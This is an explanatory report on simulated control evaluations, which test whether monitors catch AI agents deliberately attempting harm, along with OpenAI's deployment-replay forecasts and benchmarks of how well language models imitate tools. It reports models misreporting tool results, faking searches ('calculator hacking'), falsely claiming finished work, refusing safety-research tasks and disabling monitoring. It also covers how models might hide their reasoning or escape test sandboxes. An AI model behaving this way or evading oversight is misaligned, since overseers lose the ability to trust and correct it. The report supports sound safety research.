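# Simulated control evaluations of AI safeguards

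## What simulated control evaluations test

A simulated control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI model would catch it if it deliberately tried to cause harm. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety and security, presented the method in October 2026, and *Simulated Control Evaluations*, by three of its researchers (Olmo, Zhang and Tracy, 2026), describes it at length. Redwood's short description emphasizes running the test "under conditions closer to deployment", where deployment means the everyday use of a model on real work. The model under test gets the kind of tasks it would get in deployment. When it uses a tool, a language model writes the reply that the real tool would have given, so a harmful command doesn't affect any real system.

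The "control" in the name comes from AI control, a research area that Redwood introduced. It aims to limit the damage a model can do even if the model works against the people who run it.

### A coding agent under watch

Here, an agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a code repository. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent works with little or no human oversight and can delegate work to other agents.

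A developer at a software company might ask a coding agent to find out why a page loads slowly. The agent would read the repository, edit two files, run the tests from the command line and submit the change. This requires write access to the company's code, which would also let the agent delete data or slip a flaw into the product. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* lists coding assistants with this kind of access first among exposed systems.

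So the company puts safeguards around the agent. A second AI model, the monitor, reads each command and flags suspicious ones for an engineer to review. A permission limit keeps the agent away from customer records. Bengio and colleagues use "safeguard" for any protective measure, including training that makes the model safer, but this report uses the word only for measures outside the model. Companies combine several safeguards because each has known weaknesses. Human reviewers, for instance, are slow and tend to trust automated systems too much.

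Two numbers describe how well the safeguards work. The catch rate is the share of harmful attempts that they detect in time, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that they flag. Neither is very informative alone, because a monitor that flagged every command would catch every harmful attempt but raise so many false alarms that the engineers would soon stop reading its reports.

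Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, asked other firms whether anyone would catch an agent hacking another company if a developer had given it a long task and walked away. He told ITPro that without good monitoring, an agent could well be doing unwanted things without anyone noticing.

### Would it try, and would anyone catch it?

Korman's question is about the safeguards. A separate question is how likely the model is to attempt something harmful without an instruction to do so, which researchers call its propensity. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, describes unsafe propensities as tendencies that nobody explicitly taught the model and that conflict with its intended use. Propensity also differs from capability, which is what the model is able to do. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests that puts dangerous tools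 within an agent's reach, found the two largely unconnected, so greater capability does not by itself make a model safer.

One propensity test comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models from 2025 in the role of a research assistant inside an AI company. Another language model played the user and wrote the replies from the assistant's tools. The assistant's tasks included generating training data, summarising experiments and choosing a monitor, often for research meant to change how an AI model behaves. In many scenarios, that model was the assistant itself. Every scenario left room for deliberately poor work, and the researchers tested whether the assistant would sabotage the research without being told to. A grading model flagged a small number of cases. People read a subset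 of these, and all the cases they read were false positives.

That is somewhat reassuring evidence about propensity. But Souly and colleagues point out that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident of escaping notice, or only after a trigger that the test did not include. Their scenarios also cover a small part of what a research assistant could be asked to do. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* notes that unsafe propensities tend to emerge unpredictably as models grow, so good results for one model may not hold for the next. A company that relied on propensity tests alone would be assuming that none of these problems applied to its own agent.

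For a while, developers could also argue that their models could not do much harm even if they tried. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how companies relied on low scores in tests of dangerous skills, and how that argument weakens as the scores rise. Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that developers now have to argue instead that the AI cannot do dangerous things while people are watching it very closely. That argument requires evidence about how well the monitoring works.

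### Why testers tell the model to attempt harm

A year of ordinary use without incident does not necessarily show that an agent's safeguards work.

They may have had no job to do. If the agent never attempted anything harmful, the monitor never faced the thing it exists to detect, and a broken monitor would have produced the same quiet year. Nor does it help much if there were some attempts. Suppose the agent completes *N* tasks in a year, attempts harm in a fraction *p* of them, and the safeguards have a catch rate *c*. The expected number of attempts that get through is then

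*N* × *p* × (1 − *c*).

In an invented example with one attempt in every 20,000 tasks and a catch rate of 90%, 200,000 tasks would include ten attempts, of which nine trigger an alarm and one succeeds. The company sees nine alarms, but it would also see nine if there had been ninety attempts and the safeguards had caught one in ten. It cannot calculate the catch rate from ordinary use because it does not know how many attempts went unnoticed. Some missed attempts are discovered later through the damage they do, but a company can hardly rely on that.

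Ordinary use is much better for measuring false alarms. Nearly everything the agent does is harmless, so there is plenty of harmless work to check.

To measure the catch rate, testers tell a model to pursue a harmful aim during its task and count how many of its attempts the safeguards catch. Because the testers produce the attempts themselves, they know how many there were. The result also doesn't depend on *p*, the model's real propensity to make an attempt, since the test measures only what happens given an attempt. Computer security has long used the same approach in penetration testing, where authorised experts attack a company's own network to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. Those tests aren't treated as evidence of how many criminals there are.

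A catch rate of 60% in a simulated control evaluation does not mean that the agent is dangerous, and a model's attempts at harm when instructed do not show what it would do without the instruction. A high catch rate is useful even if the propensity tests were wrong about the model, which is the main reason for wanting one.

### Realism against harm

Testers can run the attempts in a purpose-built setting, with an artificial code repository, a set of invented tasks and a harmful aim for each task. They can then check what happened and wipe the machine. The company's own repository is messier, with old scripts that nobody understands, odd permissions and half-finished projects, and commands that would look alarming in the test setting may be routine there. A monitor that easily picks out harmful commands in the test could miss them in the company's repository, or raise too many false alarms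 for the engineers to handle. It could also do better than the test suggested, and the company cannot tell from the test score which will happen.

A fair amount of evidence suggests that test results can differ from results in real use, though most of it concerns how models behave, not how well safeguards perform. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evaluation gap" and cite a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI give three reasons for the gap in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Test suites cover too few of the ways people use a model. They favour difficult or hostile prompts, which testers choose because they are likely to cause failures. Models also sometimes infer that they are being tested and act differently.

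Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures will appear only in real use, however long developers test. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an example from the summer. OpenAI staff had limited use of a model trained for long-running tasks, and it failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from what it had learned.

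The alternative is to run the attempts where the agent actually works. This would make the setting realistic, and any attempt the safeguards caught would do no harm. But testers need to find the attempts that the safeguards miss, and each of those would be a real incident, such as lost data or a flaw in the product.

Close supervision of a test helps only up to a point. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) explains why an agent is harder to test safely than ordinary software. When a conventional program fails a test, it stops, and a person changes it before the next round. An agent that fails can make a new plan within the same run, write a new tool, pass work to another agent or look for a route the testers had not thought of. Testers may also have switched off some protections to see behaviour that those protections would suppress. Stopping the agent may not stop the programs it has started,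 and shutting everything down may not reverse changes it has made to another organisation's system. The people harmed may have had no part in the test. In 2026, several tests reached real systems even though their designers had meant to keep them contained.

A simulated control evaluation is meant to be realistic without being dangerous. It uses the deployment's own tasks but not its systems. In the example, the testers would take the kinds of jobs that the company's developers give the agent, add a harmful aim, and connect the agent to a tool simulator, a language model that writes what the real tool would have returned. If the agent sends a command to delete a table of customer orders, the simulator writes a plausible confirmation, but no orders are deleted. The monitor reads the command and the reply much as it would in deployment.

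Lu warns that a simulated setting is not automatically safe, because an agent may find a way out of it. A tool simulator reduces this risk because it executes nothing, but only if every tool the agent can reach is simulated.

The method also suits some safeguards better than others. A monitor or human reviewer works from a record of what the agent did, and can judge a simulated record in the same way as a real one. A permission limit, however, is part of the system that the simulator replaces. If the simulator writes "access denied", that is only a prediction of what the limit would do, and the company would still have to check the real one. That is often the easier job. Lu notes that a rule blocking internet access can work, and be tested, without any understanding of what the agent is planning.

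In the setting that Olmo and colleagues tested, simulated attempts predicted the safeguards' performance better than attempts carried out in a different test setting did. What follows draws on other evidence about how far simulation can stand in for reality and does not assess the paper's experiments. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it tests its monitoring systems on both recorded and simulated incidents, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

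### What the simulation has to get right

The tasks come first because they determine what the agent has the opportunity to do. An agent that manages user accounts has many more chances to do damage than one that corrects spelling in a manual. A test that mixed these kinds of tasks in the wrong proportions could give a misleading catch rate even if every task were authentic. Drawing tasks from the deployment's history solves much of this problem, but that history comes from work with an earlier model, and people change what they ask for when a better model arrives.

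The simulation must also produce consistent responses from the surrounding systems. If the agent deletes a file from a repository at the start of a task, the file must still be missing at the end. Souly and colleagues found that a language model simulating these systems without enough guidance could invent suspiciously convenient tools and write replies that seemed obviously fake. Such errors spread because the agent bases its next step on the last reply and the monitor reads the whole exchange. They can occur even when the tasks are perfectly realistic, so Williams and colleagues measure errors from the tasks and errors from the simulated responses separately when they forecast how models behave after release.

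The model's behaviour may be the hardest part of the simulation to vouch for. The model might recognise the simulation and act differently from how it would in real use, or it might refuse the instruction. Two of the four models that Souly and colleagues tested often refused to help with safety research that they described as inappropriate or concerning, although nobody had asked them to do anything harmful. A model that follows a harmful instruction may still carry it out badly, or differently from a model that developed the same aim unprompted. Half-hearted attempts are easier to catch, so a test full of them would overstate how often the safeguards would catch a model that was trying its best.

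## Forecasts from replayed conversations, checked against real use

In a large-scale study of OpenAI's deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues replayed the start of real ChatGPT conversations with a newer model and used its replies to estimate how often it would misbehave. They then compared the estimates with the model's record in real use. The method does not test safeguards, but like a simulated control evaluation, it assumes that what happens in a reconstruction of real work resembles what happens in the work itself. The record from real use allowed them to check that assumption.

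### How the replay works

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace one model with another. It picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model and removes everything after each one. Williams and colleagues call what remains the prefix. If a student asked for help with a physics problem, got an answer and then asked about the units, the prefix might end with the question about units.

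The new model writes the next reply, which no user sees. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers then settle on grading instructions for each kind on the list, and another language model, the grader, uses them to label the replies. If it labels 20 in every 100,000 as harassment, that rate is the forecast for harassment. After the release, the same grader applies the same instructions to the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

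In the paper's notation, *X* → *Y* is a simulation in which model *X* continues prefixes from conversations with model *Y*. Write *r*(*X* → *Y*) for the rate of some misbehaviour in that simulation and *r*(*X*) for the rate when people really use *X*. The method assumes that

*r*(*X* → *Y*) ≈ *r*(*X*).

Each simulation covers only one reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement. That is plausible for chat, but covering only one reply would be a bigger restriction for an agent that works through a long task.

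The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and all work by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the forecasts describe fairly ordinary chat.

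The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment, help with violent crime or encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concerned the model's honesty about its own work, such as whether it invented facts, claimed to have finished a task that it hadn't, or misreported what a tool had returned. One of the nine, calculator hacking, first appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had performed a search.

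### How blind the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues ran the simulation for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 long after release, when the real rates already existed. GPT-5.4 was a stricter test. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the real outcomes.

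The revision helped. The March forecasts were not clearly better than a baseline built from OpenAI's existing tests (*p* = 0.13, where *p* is the chance of a result at least this favourable if the methods were equally good), but the April forecasts were (*p* = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in their comparison figures. One had weakened that baseline, and the other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Correcting them made the simulation look worse on both comparisons, and the paper reports only the corrected analysis as its result. Because the researchers made the corrections after they knew the outcomes, they do not treat the remaining advantage over the existing tests (*p* = 0.047) as confirmed.

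### Predicting whether a problem will grow

A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts of this with those from Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI already reports at each release. The test uses real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, and it predicts that a problem will get worse if the new model fails more of them than the old one did.

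Challenging Prompts covers only nine of the disallowed-content categories. Over three launches, that gives 27 cases, and in 13 of them the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right for 84% of changes that large.

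Part of this large gap arises because the paper counts ties as misses. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where no model had failed any prompt. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. With the smaller changes included as well, the simulation was right in 20 of the 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. The simulation is ahead in each comparison, but ten or 13 cases are too few to show by how much.

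A test that contains only hard prompts can show that a model handles hard cases better, but not how often those cases arise or whether the model has started to fail on easy ones. For help with violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.2 on the hard prompts, while the rate in real use fell by more than a third.

### Predicting how large it will be

To measure how far a forecast misses, Williams and colleagues use the symmetric multiplicative error. For two rates *r*₁ and *r*₂ it is

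max(*r*₁/*r*₂, *r*₂/*r*₁).

A perfect forecast has an error of 1. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 20 and of 5 both have an error of 2. Ratios suit rare events better than differences because being off by five cases per 100,000 matters much less when the real rate is 300 than when it is 2. A small adjustment to the counts keeps the ratio finite when a behaviour never appears in a sample.

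OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of 1.5 across the forecasts. The largest errors are roughly ten times larger.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 contain both extremes. These are some of the rates that Williams and colleagues report, per 100,000 replies, with the error that would have resulted from assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would continue:

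| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of forecast | Error if unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 | 1.01 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
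| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

In the first row, the rate at which the model misreported tool results more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly.

The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation therefore predicted a large drop from GPT-5.2's real rate of 11.0, when the rate in fact roughly tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

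Across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds because the categories' rates vary so widely, from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, that any method that separates common categories from rare ones will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's old rates.

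### The trouble with beating no change

Assuming that nothing will change costs nothing, so the simulation ought to beat it. Overall it didn't.

Williams and colleagues scored the two methods with the negative log-likelihood. If *N* is the number of real replies checked, *K* the number that showed the behaviour and *p* the forecast rate, the score per reply is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

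A lower score is better because it means the real count would have been less surprising to someone who believed the forecast. The score gives more weight to common behaviours because they supply more of the evidence.

The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the statistical test did not support the claim that it was more accurate (*p* = 0.66). Its gain on misreported tool results and its loss on fabricated facts nearly cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

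Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in categories with larger changes. It predicted better than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. They suggest that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, and that the simulation had a fixed bias that put it at a disadvantage whenever little changed.

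That split is less impressive than it looks. The researchers chose the first group to include only categories where the old rate was wrong by at least 1.5. A developer also can't use the simulation only for categories that will change, because the purpose of running it is to find out which ones will.

The simulation is still worth running because it can warn of a change, which is impossible when forecasts assume no change. It gave a correct warning about misreported tool results, but also some false ones, such as a predicted rise in concealed uncertainty that did not occur. The value of these warnings depends on what a developer does with them. If a warning leads to a closer look at the replies, a false one does little harm.

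There is less evidence that the audit can find new kinds of misbehaviour. An audit of a simulation of GPT-5.1 would have found calculator hacking before release. This was the only significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic that the researchers knew of across these launches. They call the result limited evidence because the behaviour was relatively common and they ran the audit after the release. They found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations, but the check could detect only behaviours that occurred at rates above roughly 3 in 100,000.

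### Separating the two kinds of error

A forecast can fail because people hold different conversations with the new model. Or the conversations can be right while the reconstructed setting differs from the real one, so that the model behaves differently in it. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could tell these apart with one extra simulation: GPT-5.4 continuing prefixes from its own real conversations, written 5.4 → 5.4. Any difference between that simulation and GPT-5.4's real record must come from the setting, apart from chance, since the model and the conversations are the same. Any difference between 5.4 → 5.4 and the original forecast, 5.4 → 5.2, must come from the conversations. The two ratios multiply to give the full miss:

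*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)].

The errors can cancel. If the setting halved the rate of some behaviour and the older conversations doubled it, the forecast would be exactly right by coincidence, and it might be badly wrong for the next release.

For GPT-5.4, the setting caused most of the largest errors, including the miss on calculator hacking. With a perfect setting, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since a change in what people ask seems a more obvious source of error. But successive GPT-5 models were similar products with many of the same users, who probably asked for much the same things.

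The main suspected cause is that the simulation sent its prefixes to the model through different software than live conversations use, which the researchers have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem because a web search returns different results a month later, and a file may have changed or disappeared. Calculator hacking happens only when the model uses a browser, so an imperfect copy of the browser tool could plausibly suppress it, although the paper doesn't establish that this happened.

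OpenAI treats the finding as good news because its engineers can improve a setting but cannot control what users will ask. That seems right for ChatGPT. The finding is less reassuring for simulated control evaluations, where the agent's work is largely tool use and the setting has many more details to get wrong.

The choice of conversations also matters. Williams and colleagues tracked the rates week by week and found that the typical category varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions during those weeks may explain some of that variation. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period to cover more situations, but they now think the most recent ones would have been a better choice. They also warn that their results provide little evidence about a model with substantially new abilities or tools.

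### What happened at later releases

OpenAI now includes these forecasts in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. This should produce a growing record of forecasts and outcomes, but so far the record lacks a fair comparison for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave forecasts in April and described the simulation as "still experimental", with sometimes significant biases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that by July the company had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates. The company promised to make such checks a priority.

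The July card instead reports how well the improved simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's behaviour on GPT-5.5's own conversations. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content, where most errors were small enough to be due to chance, and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, where several were too large to be. This tests only the simulated setting, so it is easier than a forecast.

OpenAI also now compares simulations with each other. To predict how GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, would differ from GPT-5.5, it simulated both, which cancels any bias that affects them equally. It expected sexual content that breaks its rules to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and misrepresentation of finished work to fall by about 30%. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking, a forecast that deserves checking because the earlier version badly underestimated that behaviour.

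The same card comes closest to checking a forecast about agents against real use. OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks and had a monitor rate the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when staff used the model for real work.

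This is encouraging because disabling a monitor is much closer than a rude reply to what safeguards are meant to prevent. But the card gives no figures for the real increase. Some of the prefixes also came from work with an almost finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave the simulation an advantage that a true forecast would lack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the exercise on 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times at level 3 or above and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. OpenAI presents the result as evidence about internal use, not as a direct measure of the model's safety for outside customers.

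### Whether outsiders could do the same

Only OpenAI can replay private ChatGPT conversations. To see how well an outside auditor could do, Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to older ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish their conversations.

The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of some misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This accuracy is modest, but the conversations were two to three years old, and people had held them with much weaker models.

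Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An auditor could use such predictions to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to estimate reliably how often either occurs. Replaying WildChat conversations also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one. People wrote those conversations before the behaviour existed, so replaying old material can reveal a new fault.

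Outside auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether its behaviour was deliberately misleading. In the paper's analysis, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for concealed uncertainty grew about threefold, as one might expect when the uncertainty is left out of the model's answer.

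The method did worst on the behaviours that matter most for agents. Sheahan and Carroll singled out six categories tied to tools and longer tasks, including false claims of finished work and misreported tool results, where errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. WildChat is of little use for studying such work, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello. An outside group testing safeguards around a coding agent would need public records of agents at work and would have to show that those records resemble the company's own.

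Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies by how often a grader found anything wrong with their replies. For the 11 models that appeared in both rankings, the order almost matched that from Petri, Anthropic's automated test for serious misalignment such as deception and resistance to oversight. This could mean that everyday chat reveals how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary faults, such as giving in too easily to users or inventing facts. If so, the agreement is only weak evidence about deliberate harm.

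### From everyday faults to deliberate harm

When the forecasts succeed, they predict faults that models show unprompted and often enough to count. Nobody has a comparable record of models deliberately working against the people who run them. OpenAI reserves severity level 4 for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and as of September 2026 only false positives and artificial tests had triggered it. A forecast of zero for level 4 would match that record, but the match would not be evidence that the simulation can reveal a model with bad intentions. A simulation in which such a plan could never show up would also produce a forecast of zero.

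OpenAI's check on its forecasts also cannot detect cases that the grader misses, because the same grader labels both the simulated and the real replies. If it missed half of all cases in both, the two rates would still agree and the forecast would look perfect. This matters little when the aim is to learn whether a measured rate will rise or fall, but a control evaluation is meant to measure what the monitor misses. Williams and colleagues warn that their graders often rely on the model's reasoning to identify its intent, which future models may learn to hide. A model that did so could go undetected in both simulation and real use.

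The forecasts also leave out the safeguards. OpenAI said in April that it expected real users to see fewer bad replies than the simulation predicted, because other protections operate around the model. The simulation predicts how often the model itself produces something harmful, which is a measure of propensity. None of these studies compares a predicted catch rate with a real one, and ordinary use can't provide the real rate.

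To check false alarms, a company could borrow OpenAI's method of replaying a model on its own past work. It would rerun harmless tasks that its agent had already done, this time with simulated tools, and compare how often the monitor raised an alarm in the simulation and in the original work. A large difference would reveal a fault in the simulation before anyone relied on the catch rate it produced. Similar rates would be weaker evidence that the simulation was realistic, since a simulator might imitate routine work well but respond unconvincingly to the unusual commands involved in an attempt at harm.

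## How well language models imitate real computer systems

A coding agent learns about a company's systems mainly from what its tools return, such as a list of files or the names of failed tests. In a simulated control evaluation, a language model acting as a tool simulator writes these outputs, so the evaluation depends on how well the model can imitate a file system, a database or a web service.

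### From a command to a reply

When the agent issues a command, the testing software passes it to the simulator with a description of the system and a record of everything that has happened so far. The agent reads the simulator's reply and chooses its next command. If *c* is the description, *a*₁, *a*₂, … are the agent's commands and *o*₁, *o*₂, … are the replies, then the simulator *f* produces

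*o*ₜ = *f*(*c*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ).

A real computer keeps its files on a disk, but a basic simulator has only the text record of the session, so for every reply it must work out again which files exist, who may open them and what earlier commands changed.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents language models trained as simulators and includes a sample description for a command line. The description lists the operating system, installed programs, free disk space and current folder, then gives example commands with their replies. Testers can add conditions, such as a nearly full disk that makes a large installation fail partway. The use of language models as simulators goes back at least to ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2023), in which a language model emulated an agent's tools.

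A small mistake by the simulator can do a lot of damage. Suppose a developer asks an agent to rename *settings.txt* to *config.txt*. The agent runs the command, and the simulator correctly returns an empty reply, which means success on a real command line. The agent then edits the program to read the new file and lists the folder to check its work, but the simulator copies an earlier listing that still shows *settings.txt*.

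The agent concludes that the renaming failed and tries again. The simulator now has no consistent reply, because reporting success would contradict the first renaming and reporting that the file doesn't exist would contradict the listing. If it reports a missing file, the agent may search the disk, restore an old copy or undo its edit to the program. None of this would have happened on a real machine. A monitor reading the record might raise an alarm because the agent is moving files around for no clear reason. If the agent also had a harmful aim, the testers could not easily tell whether the monitor had reacted to the harmful command or to the confused file operations before it.

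### OpenAI's test on its own coding agent

OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT were least accurate where the reconstructed setting differed from the real one. Coding is a harder case because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change something outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues therefore tested a tool simulator on about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' work with Codex. A trajectory is a record of an agent's commands and the replies to them. They sampled at random from the trajectories for which they had the complete state of the code.

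GPT-5.4 produced the original trajectories. The researchers kept the start of each one and had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn, while GPT-5.4 wrote the tools' replies. A GPT-5.4 judge saw the shared start and both endings in random order and had to pick the real ending. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picked the simulated ending, so guessing would give 50%.

Without extra help, the simulator won 11.6% of the comparisons. The researchers then gave it four aids, including the original trajectory and a copy of the codebase from the time of the original work. With the trajectory, the simulator could give the same reply to a repeated command and a similar reply to a similar one. It could also reproduce service outages and other failures from the original run, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave. The codebase was kept in a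 container, a closed-off environment for running programs. When a command needed no network or other outside system, the simulator could run it there and return the actual output.

A searchable database of past tool calls showed the simulator what each tool's replies normally look like. Finally, read-only access to network services let it look up what a request would probably have returned. Each aid the researchers tested seemed to raise the win rate by itself, and combining aids seemed to raise it further. With all four, the rate reached 49.5%.

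The judge had picked the real ending in 88.4% of cases when the simulator had no aids, so it was not simply weak. AI agents had also revised the instructions over eight rounds, alternating between improving the simulator and improving the judge. But GPT-5.4 both wrote and judged the simulated replies, so it may have missed the same faults in both roles.

Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 redo its own work with simulated tools. It misbehaved at similar rates both times, which suggests that any remaining flaws in the simulation did not change its ordinary behaviour much.

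The win rate does not show that the replies were correct. GPT-5.5 could issue commands that GPT-5.4 never had, for which the record had no real reply to compare with. A list of plausible but nonexistent files could have fooled the judge. The win rate is also weaker evidence than it seems of how well a language model can make up replies, because some of the replies came from running real code.

These aids would help less in simulating a harmful attempt. Williams and colleagues note that the original trajectory is less useful when the new model acts very differently, and an agent with a harmful aim diverges from that trajectory at the point testers care about. The database probably contains few replies to harmful commands. The copied codebase is more useful, because the simulator can delete a file in the copy and report what happens. But a simulator that runs code and contacts network services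 is no longer harmless by design, so testers have to isolate it much as they would isolate an agent with real tools.

### Scores against real execution

Checking whether a reply is correct requires running the same command on a real system. Three benchmarks from 2026 do this in different ways, and their results are much less favorable than OpenAI's win rate.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) made the task easy in one respect by giving each model the complete data stored in a small application, such as a fund manager's records, along with the agent's command and the code that handles it. The model had to write the reply and list every resulting change to the data. The researchers ran the real code for 400 commands across 167 applications and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the result exactly.

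All seven models got the data right in 99% or 100% of cases when nothing should have changed. When something should have changed, they did so in only 10% to 23%. The results for two of the models show how much better the replies were than the data behind them:

| Changes to stored data | GLM-5, reply correct | GLM-5, data correct | GPT-5.4, reply correct | GPT-5.4, data correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
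| None | 77% | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| 1 | 96% | 64% | 84% | 60% |
| 2 | 92% | 24% | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 90% | 28% | 82% | 36% |
| 4 | 86% | 22% | 70% | 24% |
| 5 | 90% | 2% | 74% | 2% |
| 6 | 60% | 4% | 74% | 8% |
| 7–12 | 70% | 28% | 74% | 26% |

With five changes, GLM-5 wrote the correct reply in 90% of cases but got the data right in only 2%. So in at least 88% of cases the reply was correct but the data was wrong, and an agent would not have noticed the error until a later command used that data. The partial recovery in the last row comes mostly from repetitive commands, such as one that blocks ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar.

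Exact matching makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. One command, which checks a one-time password, changes five fields, including a timestamp from the computer's clock. Qwen3.5 identified all five but predicted a time 34 seconds too late, so it failed. Values that exist only once the code runs appear in about a quarter of the failures with three or more changes, so the rest must have had other causes. Turning on the models' step-by-step reasoning barely helped, and they still scored between 19% and 25% on commands that changed something.

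A simulator in use often has to infer the stored data from the record of earlier commands and replies. *GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on this harder task. Each of its 1,632 tasks gives the model such a record and one new command, whose result the model must predict. The tasks cover code, business software, games, dialogue, and mathematics and science. An automatic check compares the prediction with the result of running the command, and a language model judges cases that the check can't settle.

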